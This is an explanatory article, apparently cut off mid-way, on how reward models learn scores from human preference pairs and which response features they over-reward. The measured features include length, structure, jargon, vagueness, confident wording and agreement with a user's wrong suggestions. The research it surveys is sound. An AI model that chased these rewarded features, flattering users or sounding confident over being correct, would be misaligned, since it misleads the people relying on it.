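# Which features of a response reward models score highly, and why

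## How a reward model turns comparisons into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The network learns from many thousands of these choices and can then score responses that nobody has read. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training algorithm adjusts a language model so that its responses earn higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

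Anything that raises the reward therefore tends to become more common in the trained model's answers, whether or not the annotators had it in mind. Researchers have found rewards that rise with length, formatting and agreement with the user, but they disagree about how much the comparison data, the pretrained network and the training procedure each contribute. Their explanations all start from the same arithmetic for turning comparisons into a score.

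### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The training data consist of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked by an annotator as chosen and the other as rejected. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on good examples, sample two responses to each prompt from it, and ask people to pick the one they prefer. In its simplest form, the label records only which response won, so an annotator who picks an answer because its arithmetic is right produces the same label as one who picks it for its friendly tone.

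To get from these marks to a score, developers borrow a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors. Each competitor $i$ has a strength $p_i > 0$, and the probability that $i$ beats $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, goes through the adaptation step by step. Write each strength as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by the chosen response's term. The probability that a judge prefers the chosen response $y_c$ to the rejected response $y_r$ is then

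$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The quantity in the brackets is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the judge prefers the chosen response, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimising, on average over the pairs, the Bradley-Terry loss

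$$\ell(g) = -\log \sigma(g) = \log(1 + e^{-g}),$$

where $g$ is the reward gap. A pair with a gap of 3 costs about 0.05, a tie costs 0.69, and a pair that the model ranks the wrong way round by 3 costs 3.05. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never quite reaches zero.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) describe the formula's assumptions about annotators in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. It assumes that every response has a true value, that each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias, and that the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Using a Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve in place of $\sigma$.

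The sparsity of the data, though, probably matters more than the exact curve in determining which features score highly. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with public chatbot arenas, where 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, enough to fit a separate score for each model. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so $N$ responses come with $N/2$ comparisons, and the reward model must also score responses that appeared in none. It can only do this by computing the score from features that different responses share. A new response gets a high reward because it resembles responses that people chose in some respect, but the loss does not specify which.

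### The reward head and the arbitrary zero

Developers do not design those features by hand. A pretrained language model has a large backbone, which turns a text into a vector, and a final layer, which turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. To make a reward model, a developer drops the final layer and puts a small linear layer with a single output in its place. This is the reward head. It reads the vector at the last token of the response, because that position can draw on everything before it. Writing $h(x,y)$ for this vector, the representation, and $w$ for the weights of the head,

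$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b.$$

In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a widely studied open model, the representation has 4,096 components. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of network an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model can be trained on the same loss, but its reward is computed from a language model's log-probabilities. Ordinary training updates the head and the backbone together and, according to Lambert, most often makes a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

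The constant $b$ has no effect on the loss because it enters both rewards in a pair and cancels in the gap. Adding any function of the prompt alone, so that $r(x,y)$ becomes $r(x,y) + f(x)$, also leaves every gap unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues call two such reward functions equivalent and prove that they imply the same preference probabilities. The zero point of the reward is therefore arbitrary and can differ between prompts. If a reward model gives 5 to a limerick and 2 to an answer about income tax, the comparisons contain no evidence that the limerick is the better response to its prompt. Developers often shift the rewards to average zero by convention.

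In theory, the ambiguity is harmless for reinforcement learning, since the same paper proves that equivalent reward functions have the same optimal policy under the penalty for drifting. But it matters when someone sets a threshold on the raw score or averages it over different prompts. Comparing responses to different prompts would remove most of the ambiguity. Sun and colleagues point out that the Bradley-Terry model allows such comparisons, although current practice rarely includes them.

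Doubling every reward leaves the rankings unchanged but raises the predicted probability that one response is preferred over another from, for example, 73% to 88%, so the loss depends on the scale of the rewards.

### Logistic regression on difference vectors

Suppose now that the backbone is fixed and only the head trains. The reward gap of a pair is

$$w \cdot h(x,y_c) - w \cdot h(x,y_r) = w \cdot d, \qquad d = h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r),$$

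and the loss over $n$ pairs depends on the data only through the difference vectors $d_1, \dots, d_n$:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\big(1 + e^{-w \cdot d_i}\big).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes or a no from a list of numbers. Sun and colleagues trace the observation to work by Springall in 1973. Unusually, every example has the label "yes", because the subtraction is always chosen minus rejected. With those labels, an ordinary logistic regression could increase its intercept without limit and predict "yes" for every input. Here $b$ has cancelled, leaving no intercept, so the head can fit the labels only by finding a direction along which chosen responses lie further out than rejected ones.

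Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, froze the Skywork model's representations and fitted new heads to the difference vectors of Community Alignment, a large multi-country preference dataset. A single direction shared by all annotators ranked about 67% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 64% for the model's original head. A fixed backbone is an idealisation for a reward model trained end to end. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assume fixed features in the theorems of *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, but say in a footnote that OpenAI's InstructGPT could train its features too. A result about $w$ with $h$ held constant describes what the head does with its input features, and it can miss the effects of changes in those features during training.

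In the regression view, a feature that is equal in both responses of every pair has a zero entry in every difference vector, so the loss does not depend on its weight. For example, if both responses are always in English, or neither ever contains a threat, the comparisons carry no information about how the head should weigh language or threats. The weight stays at its initial value unless the training procedure separately pulls it towards zero. If a feature instead favours the chosen response in half of the pairs and the rejected one in the other half, those pairs do affect the weight and, other things equal, hold it near zero.

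Zhu and colleagues put the same point as an error bound. They assume that the true reward is linear with weights $\theta^\star$, write $\hat\theta$ for the estimate from $n$ comparisons in $k$ dimensions, and show that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^\star\|_{\Sigma} \le C\sqrt{\frac{k + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i d_i^\top.$$

The norm on the left weights an error in each direction by how far the difference vectors extend along it. If chosen and rejected responses never differ along a direction, an error of any size in that direction has norm zero, so the bound allows it. Reinforcement learning can later produce responses that do differ along that direction. The same paper constructs cases in which always picking the highest-scoring response falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons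 the estimate uses.

### Ten pairs, two features

A toy dataset of ten preference pairs makes the competing explanations easier to compare. Each response is represented by two numbers, the quality of its content and its length. In all ten pairs, the chosen response is better in content by 1. It is also longer by 3 in nine of them and shorter by 3 in the tenth, so the difference vectors are $(1, 3)$ for nine pairs and $(1, -3)$ for one.

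With a weight $a$ on content and a weight $b$ on length, the total loss is

$$9\,\log\big(1+e^{-(a+3b)}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{-(a-3b)}\big).$$

A head that uses content alone ($a > 0$, $b = 0$) ranks all ten pairs correctly, while one that uses length alone ($a = 0$, $b > 0$) ranks nine correctly. Fitting the labels perfectly therefore requires no weight on length, but some weight is compatible with a perfect fit. For example, $a = 4$ and $b = 1$ ranks every pair correctly, with gaps of 7 and 1, while $a = b = 1$ gets the tenth pair wrong. The max-margin solution is the smallest head that gives every pair a gap of at least 1, so it also makes no mistakes. The explanations have to account for where training ends up and how it gets there. The units also matter, since measuring length on a finer scale would make the 3s larger without changing any response.

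### What "the model likes length" can mean

Saying that a reward model "likes" a feature can mean at least three things in the literature, and even in the toy dataset one of them can be true while another is false.

A claim that a reward model favors a feature often means only that responses with the feature have higher rewards, on average, than responses without it. The head with $b = 0$ ignores length completely, but it still gives the longer response the higher reward in nine pairs out of ten, because the longer responses happen to have better content. This kind of correlation depends on both the head and the collection of responses, so a different collection can change it while the head stays the same.

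A stronger claim concerns the effect of changing the feature and nothing else. This is the feature weight: how much the reward changes when one feature of the response changes and the rest stays fixed. In the toy dataset the feature weight of length is $b$. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, set the two quantities side by side. For a feature $W$ that a response either has or lacks, the correlational measure is

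$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid W=1] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid W=0],$$

and the causal one is $\mathbb{E}[R(X,Y(1)) - R(X,Y(0))]$, where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of one response that differ in $W$ only.

Real text does not come in such versions, so Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write them. Its rewrites had side effects, such as correcting typos that it had no instruction to touch. Their remedy was to rewrite twice, there and back, and to compare the first rewrite with the second, so that the tidying-up is present on both sides and cancels. (The cancellation requires that the side effects do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and that their contribution to the reward simply adds to the rest.)

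One test of the method used film reviews, with typos added only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter of a review should not affect its reward score. But the plain comparison of averages showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the share of misspelt words, and so did a comparison of originals with single rewrites. The double rewrite gave an estimate near zero. A similar test for length used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, and a sample in which long reviews were increasingly the positive ones. The difference in averages changed with the make-up of the sample, while the double rewrite again found almost no effect. Length poses a further problem that no estimator removes. The extra words in a longer answer have to say something, so the meaning of "length alone" depends on the instruction given to the rewriter.

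The remaining meaning is geometric: how closely the head's weight vector $w$ points along a direction $v$ that represents the feature. Researchers typically find $v$ by averaging the difference between the representations of texts with and without the feature. They then measure the alignment as the product $w \cdot v$ or as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Theories about the loss and about gradient descent apply most directly to this quantity because they predict $w$. In the toy dataset, it coincides with the feature weight because length has its own axis. In a real network, the two agree only if making a text longer moves its representation along $v$ and in no other direction that affects the head's output.

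Measurements on the Skywork model suggest that the reward head's alignment with a feature may not match how the model scores text with more of that feature. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) found a cosine of 0.32 between the head and a direction for verbosity, which is large because random directions in the model's 4,096-dimensional space typically have cosines of about 0.02. In paired texts, however, the same model gave the longer version the lower reward, though three pairs are too few to establish even the sign of the effect. The cosine may also be misleading. Confidence and hedging are close to opposites, yet Nadaf's directions for them both align with the head, at 0.26 and 0.25, so the directions may share a component that has little to do with the concepts they are named for. Nadaf also added each of six concept directions to the network's internal state and found that the reward rose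 linearly, with a slope that was nearly the same multiple of the cosine for all six. A linear head would produce this result anyway if the directions were added close to it, so the result is little evidence of how lengthening a text would change its reward.

Editing the head gives better evidence that its direction affects rankings. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) collected pairs in which a reward model scored a flawed response above a sound one. For each type of flaw, they averaged the differences between the two responses' representations to get a direction. Without further training, they then subtracted from $w$ a multiple $\alpha$ of its component in the space these directions span. For the targeted types of flaw, the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by an average of 21 percentage points across eight open reward models. Setting $\alpha = 1$ would remove the component exactly,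 but the values that worked best on the development data ranged from 1.1 to 2.5. In all eight models, the best edit therefore made the head penalize those directions instead of rewarding them.

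## Length, formatting, agreement and confidence: the measured preferences

Published reward models' scores depend on many features of an answer besides its substance, including its length, its formatting, whether it agrees with the user and how confident it sounds. The size of each effect depends on the model and on how researchers measure it. For length, the choice of method can change whether the measured effect is positive or negative.

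### Regressing rewards on labelled features

The simplest method takes an existing set of responses, labels each one for certain features and checks how the reward varies with the labels. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 160,800 preference pairs from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, a collection of conversations in which annotators judged helpfulness and harmlessness. It used a small reward model, with 435 million parameters, that the open-source project OpenAssistant built on the pretrained network DeBERTa. GPT-4 Turbo marked every response as having or lacking each of 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the "target" features, the values the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a model might learn by accident.

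The regression has the form

$$r(x_i,y) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_\tau(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $t_\tau(y)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it lacks it. The constant $\alpha_i$ differs from prompt to prompt, so it absorbs the arbitrary zero point of the reward. Each $\beta_\tau$ is the difference in reward that goes with one feature when the other labels are the same. It came to 2.09 for harmlessness and 0.81 for eloquence, in a model whose rewards ran from −8.5 to 6.2. For an earlier OpenAssistant model, which had trained on three other datasets but not on hh-rlhf, the same coefficients were −0.85 and 1.40. Training on hh-rlhf therefore strengthened an intended feature and weakened an unintended one without removing it.

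A regression can control only for labelled features. If eloquent responses also tend to be better researched, and no label records the research, the regression attributes any effect of the research to eloquence. The labels are also a weak point, since Revel and colleagues found that some changed when a different language model assigned them.

### Rewriting a response to change one feature

Rewriting avoids the need to list every confounder, but a single rewrite can have large side effects. In the typo experiment by Reber and colleagues, one film review that began with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The first rewrite changed the opening but also corrected the spelling, and it scored −5.6. Comparing it with the original would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points. The second rewrite restored the vowel and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives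 an estimated effect of zero.

When Reber and colleagues tested real reward models on three public datasets, plain averages gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewrites did, and smaller effects for sentiment. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may be an artefact of naive evaluation. They also compared a popular model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, with a model from the company NCSOFT that aimed to fix several of its biases, including length. By the double-rewrite estimate, length bias improved less than it first appeared, and the newer model may have started to penalize complexity.

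Double rewriting does not remove side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite. If an instruction to lengthen a text also makes it more formal, and an instruction to shorten it makes it less formal, the estimated effect of length still includes the effect of formality. Adding a feature to responses that lack it may also change the reward by a different amount than removing it from responses that have it.

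### Setting style against correctness

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to measure how style competes with correctness in reward models' scores. It contains correct and incorrect answers to more than 1,300 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. For chat prompts, they used many examples to get GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one right and one wrong solution. For safety prompts, the correct response refuses a harmful request or helps with a request that only sounds harmful.

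GPT-4o's answers were usually detailed and formatted in Markdown, which produces headings, bold text and bullet points. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Correct chat answers averaged 423 tokens in the Markdown style, 351 in the plain detailed style and 40 in the concise style. Pairing every style of the correct answer with every style of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

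| Style of the correct answer | Against incorrect, concise | Against incorrect, detailed | Against incorrect, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the Easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard ones the incorrect answer does. The scores below are percentages of pairs ranked correctly and date from October 2024, when the Skywork model had the best overall average.

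| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| NCSOFT OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 86.5 | 71.3 | 43.3 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model's score falls 42 percentage points from Easy to Hard, although the incorrect answers contain the same kinds of mistake in both. Its Hard score is below chance, and drops to 28.4% for mathematics and 30.7% for code. The model often scores the correct answer higher in the Normal pairs, where the styles match, so in the Hard pairs the difference in style must outweigh the signal of correctness. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, another model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaced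 "superposition" with "entanglement". Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

SOLAR, a chat model used here as an implicit reward model, shows the opposite pattern and does better on the Hard pairs than on the Easy ones. A preference for elaborate style is therefore common among these models but not universal. Of the two models in the table that Reber and colleagues compared, NCSOFT's scores 7 points higher than FsfairX on the Hard pairs and 2 points lower on the Easy ones, which fits a modest reduction in the effect of style.

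Giving a model a separate output for each quality does not necessarily solve the problem. Nemotron-340B-Reward scores correctness and verbosity separately. When Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for RM-Bench's answers, the correctness score separated right from wrong answers only in the safety portion. In mathematics and code, right and wrong answers largely overlapped.

The loss on RM-Bench cannot be attributed to one feature, because the concise and detailed versions differ in content as well as length. There is some evidence that RM-Bench results carry over to language models trained with these reward models. Among the four reward models that Liu and colleagues compared, those with higher Hard scores in chat produced language models whose benchmark results dropped less after a statistical adjustment for length and Markdown. Four cases are too few to say how strong the relationship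 is.

### Length

The newest direct measurements come from *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026), which tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI) and, as an older comparison, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model. At the time, Skywork's Llama-based model led RewardBench 2, a public test of how well reward models rank responses.

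The length test used grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer without becoming more or less correct. For each problem, the test used one correct and one incorrect solution from 100 generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. If length had no effect, the reward model would rank the original and expanded versions above the incorrect solution equally often. The first two columns of figures below give the results in percent, and the others are for the hedging and agreement tests described later.

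| Reward model | Correct solution wins, concise | Correct solution wins, verbose | Points lost when the correct answer hedges | Follows a wrong suggestion | Follows a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 95.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 | 99.6 |
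| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 | 89.3 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones of equal length, but it ranked the correct one higher 84% of the time when that solution was lengthened. The same change lowered the accuracy of the four newer models by 8 to 25 points. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to overcorrection, since the developers of these models curated their data to discourage a preference for verbose answers. The test uses single rewrites, so any mistake or change of tone introduced during the expansion counts as an effect of length. This problem is probably milder than with the film reviews, because the same language model wrote both versions.

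Yet the same four models give higher rewards to longer responses on average. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. Part of this correlation comes from pooling responses to different prompts, whose rewards need not share a zero point. If prompts that call for long answers get high rewards, a correlation appears even when length makes no difference within any prompt. Fein and colleagues also sampled 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The average absolute correlation was 0.32 with all prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts. Within prompts, the correlation ranged from −0.06 for the AllenAI model to 0.17 for DeBERTa. Only the correlation within prompts matters when someone uses a reward model to pick the best of several answers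 to one question.

None of these tests measured what people would have chosen. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected human votes on the same pairs that they gave to reward models. For each of five features, they took 100 queries and used the double rewriting of Reber and colleagues to produce two versions of an answer, one with more of the feature and one with less. Three people judged each pair. The four reward models, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, had all been trained on a preference collection that Skywork published in 2024. For length, the rewriting instruction was to make the answer longer and change nothing else. On average, the models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 33.7%.

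### Lists, jargon and vagueness

Structured layouts have a much larger effect than length in this study, and people share the preference. The reward models scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs, at about the same rate as the human voters, and disagreed with the human majority on only about one pair in eight. (The paper's appendix prints an instruction about removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but it leaves the exact wording of the structure test uncertain.)

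The reward models scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, which is close to indifference on average, but people chose it in only 20.9%. The vagueness test used mostly research questions about language processing, and the vague version of each answer mentioned many aspects of the topic without explaining any. The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

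The vagueness result calls for some caution. Because the questions required expertise, Bharadwaj and colleagues cast the human votes themselves, knowing what the study was about. Their example of a vague answer also uses labelled headings, while the specific answer is in paragraphs. If that is typical, some of the apparent preference for vagueness is a preference for structure. A second rewrite would not remove this confound, because answers gain headings when rewritten to be broad and lose them when rewritten to be specific.

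To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues labelled 2,500 pairs from the models' training data. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of 0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with human choices. The training data thus favours these features slightly, and the models depend on them more strongly, although people judging rewritten pairs may also notice a feature more easily when it is the only difference.

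They then trained the models further on new pairs, each matching the original chosen response with a rejected response to which GPT-4o had added the unwanted feature. Training against length, jargon and vagueness together reduced the share of pairs in which the longer version scored higher from 60.1% to 45.2%. The corresponding share fell from 47.5% to about 23% for jargon and from about 61% to 38.5% for vagueness. Average accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, dropped by about 0.9%. Separate training against structure and flattery increased disagreement with people from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, but with 100 pairs per feature, neither increase is statistically distinguishable from zero.

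### Agreement with the user

A reward model may score a false answer highly because the user has already said that it is true. To isolate this effect, Fein and colleagues kept only the multiple-choice questions on which a given reward model ranked the correct option first, then added a sentence to the prompt in which the user proposes an answer. If the model then favors a wrong proposal, it has switched from the correct answer. The filter addresses a fair complaint about earlier tests, that an evaluator that can't identify the correct answer may reasonably defer to the user.

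All five models followed wrong suggestions, at rates from 24% for Skywork-Qwen-8B to 63% for DeBERTa. DeBERTa followed right suggestions at nearly the same rate, 60%, so the user's opinion had largely replaced any signal of correctness the model had shown before. The AllenAI model followed almost every right suggestion, but also 58% of the wrong ones. All the models except DeBERTa are recent. Their rates vary widely, even though three of the five come from one series with the same training procedure. Fein and colleagues could not reduce agreement with false claims without also reducing agreement with true ones or causing other problems.

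Bharadwaj and colleagues tested a milder form of agreement, in which the answer validates the user's perspective and echoes their wording. They wrote queries that state an opinion, such as a suggestion that modern art is lazy. People chose the agreeable answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. But when GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were prompted to pick the better answer, they chose the agreeable one in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs. Findings about flattery in language models used as judges therefore cannot be assumed to hold for reward models that produce a score.

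Positive tone in general has a weaker effect. Revel and colleagues had a small language model, Mistral 7B, rewrite a random 1% of the hh-rlhf pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The DeBERTa model's rankings matched the annotators' on 74% of pairs before the rewrite and 71% after. Of the five features they tracked, only sentiment had a significant effect. When the chosen response became less positive, the odds of a new error rose by a factor of 1.13. The paper also reports a factor of 1.12 for when a response becomes more positive. Its notation indicates the rejected response, which makes sense, but the accompanying sentence refers to the chosen one.

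### Expressed confidence

Hedging lowers the reward in almost every test that Fein and colleagues ran. They took answers from four question sets and put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of them. They propose an ordering that a well-behaved reward model should respect. With $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $+U$ for the added uncertainty,

$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I).$$

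The ordering allows a reward model to score direct answers above hedged ones when both are correct. It requires only that a hedged correct answer score above any wrong answer, and that a wrong answer score higher with a hedge than without one.

The five models violate both conditions. On average, the share of pairs in which the correct answer beat the incorrect one fell by 22.6 percentage points when only the correct answer contained the hedge. On mathematics questions, the leading Skywork-Llama model scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one in only 26.5% of pairs. When both answers were wrong, it scored the hedged version higher in 0.7% of pairs. The penalty for hedging also barely depends on whether the model ranks the answers correctly. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the Skywork-Llama model scored the direct form of the correct answer above the hedged form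 in 99.7% of questions where it ranked the answers correctly and 98.6% of those where it ranked them wrongly. The AllenAI model is an exception on one set of factual questions, where the corresponding figures were 84.6% and 23.5%, so its scores for hedging did follow its accuracy there.

Nadaf's directions for confidence and hedging both aligned with the head of an earlier Skywork model, but the newer models here clearly favour one kind of wording over the other.

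In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached a statement of low, medium or high confidence to the correct answer and recorded which level got the highest reward. In a well-calibrated reward model, high confidence would score highest on questions the model ranks correctly, and low confidence on the others. The rank correlation between the highest-scoring level and the model's correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Qwen-based models, and zero for DeBERTa. Most of the variation in the highest-scoring level was therefore unrelated to whether the model could identify the right answer.

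### The style of particular models, and the order of the options

Many preference datasets consist largely of text from a few families of language models, so a reward model might learn to recognise the typical wording of one of them. Fein and colleagues measured this by asking how probable a response is under language model $m$ compared with other language models. Let $s_m(y\mid x)$ be the log-probability that $m$ gives to the response, divided by its length in bytes. The relative familiarity of the response to $m$ is then

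$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y \mid x) - \operatorname{median}_{p \ne m}\, s_p(y \mid x).$$

The subtraction matters because some text is predictable to every model. The researchers computed this quantity for ten language models on 4,800 responses and correlated it with the rewards. The average absolute correlation was small, between 0.08 and 0.12. But text that was relatively typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got higher rewards from all five reward models, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, and text relatively typical of Llama-2-7B-Chat got lower rewards from all three Skywork models. Squaring the largest correlation suggests that a single language model's style can account for up to about 14% of the variation in reward rankings.

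This is a correlation over existing responses that were not rewritten, so it cannot separate the effect of familiar wording from that of answer quality. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is newer and more capable than Llama-2-7B-Chat, and responses that resemble its output may be better. There is also little evidence here that each reward model favours the style of its own base model. The correlation with the style of Qwen3-8B was 0.06 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and the correlation with the style of Qwen3-0.6B was −0.05 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B.

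Answer order differs from the other effects because it is a feature of the prompt, not the response. A reward model that scores one response at a time can be influenced by where the correct option appears in a list inside the question, though not by the order in which two responses are presented. When the user's message ended with a sentence listing the possible answers, DeBERTa was more accurate if the correct one came last, and the four newer models were more accurate if it came first. The difference reached 37 percentage points for DeBERTa and 24 for Skywork-Llama, both on mathematics questions, but for Skywork-Llama it was zero on BigBench, a mixed collection of reasoning tasks. When the options were labelled A to D, the standard deviation of the newer models' accuracy across positions was between 1 and 17 points, depending on the model and the dataset.

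### When a preference for style is legitimate

People often do want detail, clear layout and a direct answer, so a reward model that scores these features highly may be reflecting their preferences accurately. *SEAL* distinguishes target features from spoiler features by what the developer intended, but many users would count eloquence as a virtue. The clearest case in the measurements is structured layout, which the reward models and the human voters preferred at about the same rate. Removing that preference would make the models predict human choices less accurately.

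Longer answers usually contain more information, which is a good reason for a reward model to score them higher. But when the extra words added nothing, people preferred the shorter version two times out of three, while the reward models still tended to score the longer one higher. Preferences about jargon may depend more on the audience. The instruction asked for language suited to technically proficient readers, but the voters were members of the public in the United States and Britain, and specialists might have voted differently.

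The human votes are a noisy standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far the three voters agreed by dropping ties, then counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Voters who flipped coins between the two versions would average 75%. The actual voters averaged 86% for vagueness and 81% for structure, but 72% for length and 74% for agreement with the user. On the last two features, the majority vote on a particular pair may be due to chance, so a reward model that disagrees with it may not be wrong. The overall rates, such as 60% against 34% for length, are more reliable because they do not depend on who was right about any single pair.

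The *SEAL* data also leave it unclear whether a reward model is wrong when it disagrees with annotators. After training, the DeBERTa model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs, including 8% that the earlier model had ranked correctly. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither response in 73% of all pairs. Where they did favour one, they matched the annotators' choice in 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked correctly, but in only 34% of those that both ranked incorrectly. Some apparent errors may therefore come from mistaken or arbitrary human labels, although GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models could also share a bias.

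A preference for style is hardest to defend as a matter of taste when it outweighs correctness. The chat portion of RM-Bench leaves some room for argument, because a reader may accept one wrong term in a long and otherwise useful explanation. But better formatting doesn't make up for a program that fails its tests or a wrong answer to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o's summaries may have left a necessary step out of some correct solutions, which would make the Hard pairs somewhat less clear-cut. The tests of hedging and of agreement with the user also compare a true answer with a false one. In these models, the preference for confident wording is often strong enough to rank the false answer first, whereas it would be harmless if it only decided between correct answers.

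## How the comparison data sets the weights

Reward models may favour long, confident or agreeable responses simply because annotators choose them more often. A network that learns to predict those choices has to give weight to features that help predict them. Under ideal conditions, the Bradley-Terry loss also determines how large each weight is.

### The log-odds of human choices

Suppose that many annotators compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them choose the first. If $g$ is the reward of the first response minus that of the second, the average loss on these comparisons is

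$$-p\log\sigma(g) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(g)\big).$$

The slope of this curve is $\sigma(g)-p$, so the loss falls as $g$ grows until the predicted probability $\sigma(g)$ reaches $p$, and rises after that. The minimum lies at

$$g = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the log-odds of the choice.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the same result for all pairs at once. They split the average loss into two parts. The first comes from the annotators' unpredictability, which no reward function can reduce. The second measures the mismatch between the predicted and actual choice probabilities, and is zero only when they agree. If some reward function reproduces every probability, it minimizes the loss, and any other function that does so must have the same reward gaps on almost every pair the data can contain.

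The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward function that can take any value on any response. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so a network that could fit each pair separately would keep widening the gap between the two responses' rewards, pushing the predicted probability of each choice toward 100%. It can estimate a probability such as 60% only by pooling pairs that share features.

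The preferences also have to fit the Bradley-Terry model, which requires log-odds to add across comparisons. If 73% of annotators choose A over B and 73% choose B over C, the log-odds are about 1 for each pair. The log-odds for A over C must then be about 2, which means 88% must choose A over C.

### From 60% to every time

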